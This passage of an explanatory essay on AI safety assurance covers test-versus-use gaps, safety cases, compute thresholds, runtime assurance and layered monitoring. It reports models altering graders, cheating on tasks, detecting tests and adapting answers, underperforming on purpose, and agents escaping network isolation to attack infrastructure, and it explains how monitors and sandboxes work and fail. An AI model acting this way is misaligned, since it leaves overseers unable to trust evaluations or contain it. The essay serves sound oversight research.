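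That is harder to achieve for agents, because a replayed agent may request a file that has since changed or try to send a real message. Williams's group had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. A third model then compared real and simulated records, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original record, the code as it stood that day, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

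Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private user conversations. Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An outsider could therefore roughly check a company's forecasts.

Replaying old conversations with a new model can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will try once a model can do something new.

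### When the test is not like the use

The evaluation gap, the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in use, would exist even if models did not know they were being tested. Real users ask different questions, and a model in a product has different tools and instructions. For example, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was far less likely to attack infrastructure in some tests when it had ChatGPT's instructions and software, which testing the model alone could not have shown.

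Models can also earn good scores in ways the testers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that METR saw models change the code that scored their work and that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. A model that cheats this way may look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that dangerous capabilities will go unnoticed before release.

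Tests can also miss problems because they come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September by Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, points out that outsiders usually examine only the finished model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It would benefit from this because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

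### Models that recognise tests

Language models are very good at distinguishing tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched its written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for passages about how graders or overseers would respond.

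| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |

The first column measures what the model can work out when asked. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as a question laid out like an exam. The other columns measure what came up unprompted, which was much less. Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real use, which may be the method's greatest advantage.

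Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. Each model was doing a long task when it met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

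Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but they did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence may continue past a warning that would stop it in real use.

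A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this, though the two findings may agree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time, and 53% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. It also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to telling the model what the test is for and may explain the apparent contradiction. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

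Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming problem with a flawed scoring system. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it has mainly become better at avoiding traps that are easy to recognise. This is another reason to be cautious about Fable 5.2's good score in Anthropic's own audit.

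Counting how often models mention tests is not a reliable way to track how often they recognise them. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned them less often.

The longer-term trend toward awareness of tests is clearer. OpenAI found that reasoning about tests and oversight increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, although that training was meant to make them more capable. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For instance, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that a scenario was probably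 fictional.

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI published an account of its own methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The article also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned British policymakers that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly.

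OpenAI avoids depending on one kind of test. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, replayed conversations, and audits that search for misbehaviour. These methods have different weaknesses. For instance, a model may recognise a fixed test, but a replayed conversation gives it few clues that it is being tested. Several of the methods share a weakness, however, because graders often look for bad intentions in the model's written reasoning, where newer models reveal less.

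Models' ability to recognize tests provides some of the strongest support for premise 3, though not for the reason stated in the premise. Test results fail to predict behavior here because the model acts differently when tested than when in use, and even a model with simple internal workings could do this if it could tell the two situations apart.

### How a safety case works

No single test settles whether a model is safe to use, so a developer has to explain why several incomplete pieces of evidence are enough. This written explanation is called a safety case. It contains a claim about a particular system in a particular use, an argument that would establish the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. It should also list reasons to doubt the argument and answer them.

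For example, a shop that wants an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month might claim that wrongful refunds will cost no more than $3,000 a month. To support this claim, the shop would multiply the number of wrongful refunds by the most that each can cost.

The shop runs the agent on 3,000 past requests, and staff find no wrongful refunds. This implies, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, or an average of at most 10 wrongful refunds a month. The payment system rejects any refund above $200. If the average were 10, there would be about a 5% chance of more than 15 wrongful refunds in a month, and 15 refunds of $200 total $3,000.

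The doubts are more interesting than the calculation:

- The staff may have missed some wrongful refunds. The shop could plant a few known ones among the records and see how many they catch.
- The supplier may update the model. The shop could treat the case as void until somebody repeats the test.
- Customers may change their behaviour once they know that a machine is deciding. The old requests provide no evidence about this.

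The last doubt could defeat the case. The test did not cover requests written to fool the agent, so if a fraudster found wording that always worked and shared it widely, the cost could approach $2 million a month. More tests on old requests would not help, but the shop could have the payment system stop automatic refunds when a day's total goes well above normal. That part of the argument would hold even if nobody had foreseen the trick, as long as the payment system worked.

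A safety case can therefore combine forecasts with safeguards that don't rely on them, and a reader can see which parts of the case depend on which others. This is its main advantage over a list of test scores.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged review

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The emphasis on training makes sense because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly running a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

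OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is close to the argument from complexity, but OpenAI's conclusion is milder than step 5, since it still aims for safety cases, which are partly attempts to predict.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases tied to stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. At public release, the company adds protection against misuse by outsiders.

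Releasing a model in stages also provides a large sample of real use before the full release. If a service with 100 million uses a day first opens a new model to 1% of its traffic, it collects 3 million uses in three days. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while the old model would still handle the other 99% of traffic. Testers don't have to guess how people will use the model, but attackers may wait for the full release, and some harms take longer than three days to appear.

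The main objection to safety cases comes from industries that have used them for decades. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that the aircraft was safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticizes safety cases more generally, because a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

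An AI company has the same temptation, plus a commercial reason to release the model soon. It could pay a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case and let that team delay a release, or it could let outsiders read the evidence. Neither fully solves the problem. Outsiders, for example, see only what the company shows them. Still, the Nimrod case counts against badly prepared safety cases more than against putting the argument in writing. Without a document, Haddon-Cave would have had more trouble finding out what everyone had assumed.

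### Which models the law singles out

Lawmakers cannot demand this much work for every model, so they need a simple way to choose which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk" to test their models, including by attacking them, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others.

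California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. TensorFeed reports that the act took effect on 1 January 2026 and that its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published such a framework in May to cover both laws.

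OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the assessments cover released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. The coverage of internal models matters because the July attack came from internal testing.

A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and the model cannot change that figure by behaving well in a test. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold exempts small companies.

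Training compute is a poor measure of unpredictability, though. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, fell below California's compute threshold. Within the Llama family, the larger models' errors were easier to forecast. A compute threshold also doesn't account for a model's tools and instructions, which can greatly change its behavior without new training. Compute is a better guide to a model's capabilities, and so to how much harm it might cause, than to how predictable it is.

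Some developers would rather measure capability directly. OpenAI has asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and its internal rules already work this way. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at that level.

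Measuring capability tracks the danger more closely than measuring compute, but it relies on tests and so shares their weaknesses. A developer that sets and marks its own tests has a reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. The model might also fall short on purpose, as Astra could when testers told it to evade monitoring. A compute figure cannot be distorted in that way, so there is a case for using both measures, compute to determine who has to run the tests and capability to determine how strong the safeguards must be.

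Neither threshold measures unpredictability itself, but a regulator could measure it by requiring developers to forecast before release how often each kind of failure will occur, and later to publish the actual rates. Williams and colleagues came close to this for GPT-5.4, although their forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release. If a company's forecasts were usually within a factor of two of the actual rates, it would have shown that it could predict its model's common failures. If they were often wrong by a factor of 20, the regulator would have reason to require safeguards that do not depend on the company's forecasts.

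## Limits that hold whatever the model does

A company that can't predict how its model will fail can still limit where the model is used and what it can do. Engineers have long set such limits for vehicles and aircraft. Their methods require accurate predictions about everything around the complicated part of a system, though not about that part itself. Those predictions are much harder to make for a general-purpose model than for a car.

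### Operating boundaries

Makers of automated vehicles start by stating the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain. In BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these conditions can include weather, place, time of day and kind of road. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives examples such as a slow shuttle that keeps to set routes in a city and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

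Under guidance from the University of York, the makers then have to show that the vehicle drives safely within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when that happens, for instance by handing control to a human driver. Makers who cannot show enough of this may have to narrow the domain, perhaps by ruling out driving at night.

A car that could drive itself anywhere would be at "level 5", the top of the industry's scale. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes such a car's domain as unlimited. A general-purpose model is closer to that car than to the shuttle, because people use it for almost any subject and can type whatever they like.

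Language also makes a boundary hard to detect. A car can measure rain, but no instrument measures whether a conversation has become dangerous. The question "How much of this medicine would kill someone?" is routine from a nurse but alarming from a person in despair. Tools add to the difficulty because an agent that can open web pages may read instructions that a stranger planted there, and one that can run code can do almost anything the computer allows.

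A company can still draw an operating boundary around a particular use of a model. Actions are usually easier to limit than topics, because ordinary software can check exactly whether an agent is trying to send money, but not whether a paragraph amounts to medical advice.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

One way to enforce the boundary is to pair a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, as the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). The complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a switching rule hands control to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is a leading form of runtime assurance.

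Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with list sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

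Checking that a list is in order can take far fewer comparisons than sorting it. For a million items, the checker makes 999,999 comparisons, while a slow sorting method such as bubble sort may need about 500 billion.

Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether a command would keep the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. The system rejects any command that might not, and carries out the complex controller's other commands without knowing whether they are correct. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older design can manage.

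The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers needed to know how an F-16 moves and how sharply it can pull out of a dive, but they did not need to predict what the pilot would do.

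### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Hobbs and colleagues use a car approaching a wall to explain the switching rule. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The simple controller therefore has to take over earlier, while the car can still stop.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. With *v* for speed and *a* for braking, its stopping distance is:

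*v*²/2*a* = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

At 30 metres per second it would be 90 metres, so the rule has to depend on speed as well as distance.

The computer checks the gap only at intervals, so the takeover also needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it, based on the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the situation can change. If the computer checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, the car could cover 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the simple controller should take over if the gap is less than about 43.2 metres.

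The rule works because, while the car brakes steadily, every metre it travels reduces both the gap and the stopping distance by one metre. If the gap is longer than the stopping distance when braking begins, it therefore stays longer by the same amount until the car stops. This proof depends only on the car, its brakes and the wall, so it holds whether the complex controller is a neural network or an impaired driver.

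This is the best case for step 5 of the argument from complexity, the claim that unpredictable systems need safeguards that work without prediction. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safeguard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. They add that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

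However, the proof holds only if the brakes are at least as strong as assumed. If the road is icy and the brakes are half as strong, a car that starts to brake 43.2 metres from the wall will hit it at almost 14 metres per second. The engineers therefore still have to predict road conditions, even though they no longer have to predict what the controller will do.

Even for machines, the switching rule remains the difficult part. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its simple controller may have to fly it in safe circles. For complicated machines, engineers often cannot work out every state from which the simple controller could recover, so they use a smaller set that they can prove safe. As a result, the simple controller takes over more often than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this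 as the main constraint on such designs.

### An agent with a spending cap

The same scheme works outside vehicles. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to keep the dose safe however often the patient presses the button.

An office could treat an AI agent in the same way. Suppose the agent buys supplies, and a short conventional program outside the model approves or rejects each action. The program lets the agent search a catalogue, ask approved suppliers for quotes, and order from them for delivery to the office. It rejects any order that would take the month's spending above $5,000. After a rejection, the agent stops and a member of staff decides what to do.

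The cap needs an equivalent of the braking margin. Suppose the office has spent $4,000 of its $5,000 cap when ten copies of the agent each order $900 of goods at the same moment. If the program counts only payments that have already gone through, it will approve all ten orders, because each one fits within the remaining $1,000, and the total will reach $13,000. To prevent this, the program has to count the money as spent as soon as it approves an order.

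With that corrected, the program stops the agent from emptying the account or paying a stranger, whatever its reason for trying. Nobody has to foresee whether the agent will misread a price or follow instructions that an attacker hid on a web page.

The program does not stop the agent from doing harm through permitted actions. The agent could spend $4,999 on staplers, although that loss has a limit. A request for a quote is more worrying, because the agent could put customers' private details in the text. The office could replace the text with a form that accepts only a product code and a quantity, but then the agent couldn't ask whether a chair suits somebody with a bad back. Each such restriction removes some of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

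Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be unsafe. If an agent has cancelled an office's old insurance and the program then blocks it from buying the new policy, the office is uninsured. The program should have allowed the cancellation only once the new policy was in force, so that blocking a later action would not leave the office without cover.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software. Similarly, a limit on permitted actions holds whatever the model does only if the model cannot corrupt or bypass the software that enforces it. This is harder to achieve with an AI agent than with faulty software, because the agent may look for a way around the limit. During the tests of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to get it.

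### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving much more about an agent than that it stays within a budget. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that above some level of risk its developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They compare AI to bridge-building, reporting that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

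Their guarantee has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The braking rule already has all three. Its world model is the equation for the car's motion, plus an assumption about the brakes. Its specification is that the gap never reaches zero, and the verifier would check the short proof that the rule meets this specification.

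The AI can remain a black box if a verifier can show that the AI's outputs are acceptable. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a cautious verifier can reject anything it cannot prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Their more ambitious examples include household robots and an AI that diagnoses diseases.

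### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to describe accurately. If the model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe over *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an *ε* of 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 99% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 100,000. Estimating *ε* also requires evidence about rare situations, which is hard to get from tests.

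Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but they want a world model that people can inspect, and the AI's knowledge of the world could be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can read. An AI could also do serious damage by accident, without any reliable plan.

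People are the hardest thing to model. Worden, who also wants to put neural networks inside provably safe guardrails, argues that a world model must cover social life as well as physics because AI can do unforeseen harm in both. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour. They propose listing a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a wide range leaves few actions that the verifier can approve. For example, if the range includes a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the verifier may be able to approve a car only while it is parked.

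The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. An engineer who knows that a proof depends on dry roads can fit a sensor that detects ice and slows the car. For automated vehicles, they recommend monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold and a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety rules when they don't.

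### Whether anyone can define harm

A specification is easy to write for the braking car but very hard for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead prohibit advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases.

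Developers could track something easier to measure than the harm itself, such as the number of complaints. A capable system may then find ways to lower that number without reducing the harm, for instance by flattering users so that they don't complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This works when the harm is a physical event, but helps much less when the harm comes from bad advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. People would still have to decide which answer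 they wanted.

They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for. That is a fair defence of their proposal against its rivals, but harm is still just as hard to define. A company testing a model can at least ask people to judge individual answers without first defining harm for every case.

### The falling cost of proof

The work required used to be the most practical objection to the verifier. Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Almost all of the effort goes into finding a proof, because a computer can check a finished one mechanically.

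AI has made it much easier to find proofs. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, for which general-purpose models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded 82% of the time in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in the two others. In early 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used file compression program, in the proof language Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a separate program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

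For ordinary software, then, cost is quickly becoming a poor reason to do without proofs. Proofs about neural networks themselves are harder to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann concedes that it may not be possible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests using certificates instead, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The braking proof contains a simple one, the gap minus the stopping distance. As long as that number stays above zero, the car can still stop. An AI could search for similar quantities in systems too complicated to analyse by hand.

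Making proofs easier to produce does not help to define harm. The theorem about zlib is true and useful, but it does not require files to get smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. People notice that omission at once because they know what compression is for, but an omission in a specification for harmless medical advice could go unnoticed until somebody got hurt. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

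Making software proofs easier to produce strengthens simpler limits, such as confining an agent or capping its spending. The software that enforces these limits is ordinary code with a fairly clear specification, so developers could prove that it has no security holes of certain kinds. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA built verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Such proofs usually don't cover the hardware, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have got into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

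### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally directed and Ammann now runs. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

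The programme has since changed course. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann wrote in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly.

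ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that use AI to prove that software and hardware are secure. The projects cover systems ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A separate team will attack what they build. Work also continues on open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

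Its main effort has therefore moved from proving that an AI's actions are safe to using AI to prove that other software is secure. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, and did not report that guarantees had proved impossible. But the change leaves the boldest idea of 2024, a gatekeeper for powerful general-purpose AI, without a large practical trial.

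### A predictor that takes no actions

Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed a less rigid guardrail in 2025. As Worden describes it, the "Scientist AI" forms theories from evidence and answers questions about what would happen if an agent took a given action, but takes no actions in the world itself. A separate rule can then block any action whose estimated risk is too high.

The predictor keeps several theories in mind and weights each by its probability. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder. The predictor gives a 95% chance that the folder holds temporary files, in which case the risk of serious harm is 0.1%. It gives a 5% chance that the folder holds the only copy of customers' records, in which case the risk is 90%. The overall risk is:

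0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 = about 4.6%

A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion. An estimate based only on the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.1%, and the guardrail would have allowed the deletion.

Unlike a list of permitted actions, this guardrail could catch harm that an agent does through a normally harmless action. It also doesn't need a complete definition of harm in advance, because people could put the question in ordinary language. But it gives weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, and they place a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2.

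Researchers disagree mainly about what the predictor should be made of. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training neural networks to estimate such probabilities, with estimates that should improve as developers spend more on training. Worden would allow only conventional software or explicit symbolic rules, arguing that nobody has a usable theory of how a neural network behaves. If Worden is right, a neural-network guardrail has the same weakness as the agent it guards. The predictor's job is easier, though, because it receives each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so nobody has to forecast what the agent will choose. Developers can also compare many of its estimates with what happened.

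A guardrail's risk estimates would be hard to check for rare disasters, because there are few results to compare them with. An agent that keeps proposing new plans until one passes will also tend to find plans whose risk the guardrail has underestimated. Even if every estimate is accurate, small risks add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 1% a day and 97% over a year. The guardrail would therefore need to limit the total risk of an agent's work as well as the risk of each action.

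## Layered safeguards while a model is running

If one guardrail underestimates a risk, another safeguard may still stop the action. Developers therefore rely on defence in depth, which OpenAI describes in *How we think about safety and alignment* as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy." The added safety depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### What each safeguard is for

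Some protection comes from the model's own training. Developers write rules, for example that an agent should ask before it deletes a user's files, and reward the model for following them. Training is the safeguard most likely to help in situations that nobody listed, because a model may apply what it learned to a new case. This depends on the model having learned what the developers meant and applying it in unfamiliar circumstances, which long tasks can make less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that extra training on this helped.

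Classifiers let a service block harmful requests from unpredictable users without developers having to foresee each one. A classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category, such as help with making a biological weapon, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold. This works only if new requests resemble the examples used to train the classifier, and it doesn't protect against harms that developers didn't define as a category in advance.

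Monitors are for unpredictable conduct by the model itself, such as an agent that respects a limit on one attempt and breaks it on the next. The cheapest kind is an activation probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. In its simplest form it calculates a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The *x* values are activations, and developers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples of good and bad behaviour. The model has already calculated its activations, so the probe adds little computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which probes run first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it and a further automated investigation, before staff respond. Every stage depends on misconduct leaving a recognisable trace in the activations, the text or the actions.

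Limiting a model's permissions protects against bad actions whatever their cause, as long as the barriers hold. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three barriers around OpenAI's research models. A sandbox restricts what a model can touch, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models search these barriers for gaps.

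Human approval suits unusual actions that are hard to undo. It depends on the person being able to tell good actions from bad ones and still paying attention after dozens of requests. Approving steps one at a time also works poorly on long tasks, because steps that each look harmless can add up to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI saw this happen with an internal model and now has a monitor examine the whole series of steps. OpenAI also generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to run Auto-Review, a program that flags risky-looking operations and returns them to the user.

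Halting the model is the last resort for problems that the other safeguards miss. The people who stop a job don't need to know why the model misbehaved, but something has to alert them, and the harm has to build up slowly enough that stopping the job prevents some of it. Halting an agent after its hundredth bad purchase still saves money, but halting comes too late if the agent's first action was to send customers' records to a stranger.

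### The arithmetic of defence in depth

The argument for using several layers is that their miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would then all miss the same action 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Real safeguards are rarely that independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason, and a simple model from reliability engineering shows how much it matters. Let each layer miss a fraction *q* of dangerous actions, and let a fraction *β* of those misses come from one cause that defeats every layer. Together, *n* layers then miss about:

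*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*

If *q* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.2, so a fifth of each layer's misses share a cause, the first term is 2%. With three layers, the second term adds only 0.05%, so the total is still about 2%, roughly 20 times the 0.1% for independent layers.

| Layers | Missed if all are independent | Missed if a fifth of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
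| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

In the last column, a fourth layer adds almost no protection, but cutting the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth would lower the total for three layers to about 1.1%. Once a developer has a few layers, making them fail for different reasons usually helps more than adding another.

Many shared causes could make several safeguards fail at once. An agent and a monitor built on the same model may misread the same web page. If a model writes out less of its reasoning, two monitors that read that reasoning will both be less able to track what the model is doing. A person can also be the shared cause, such as a manager who decides to switch off several safeguards for a test.

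OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious cases from detectors that use little computation to ones that use more, and a case that needs human judgement reaches a person only if every stage passes it on. This saves computation, but a single stage can lose a case, whereas independent layers miss a case only if all of them miss it. If four stages each passed on 90% of the real cases they received, staff would see only 0.9^4 of them, about 66%. To judge such a system, a developer needs to know how many real cases lead somebody to act, which is much more useful than knowing how many the first probe flags.

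Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If three safeguards each block 1% of harmless actions, for unrelated reasons, together they block almost 3%.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

Many of these safeguards are themselves language models, so the models' mistakes may be the most important shared cause. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that. In simplified form, it is:

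similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

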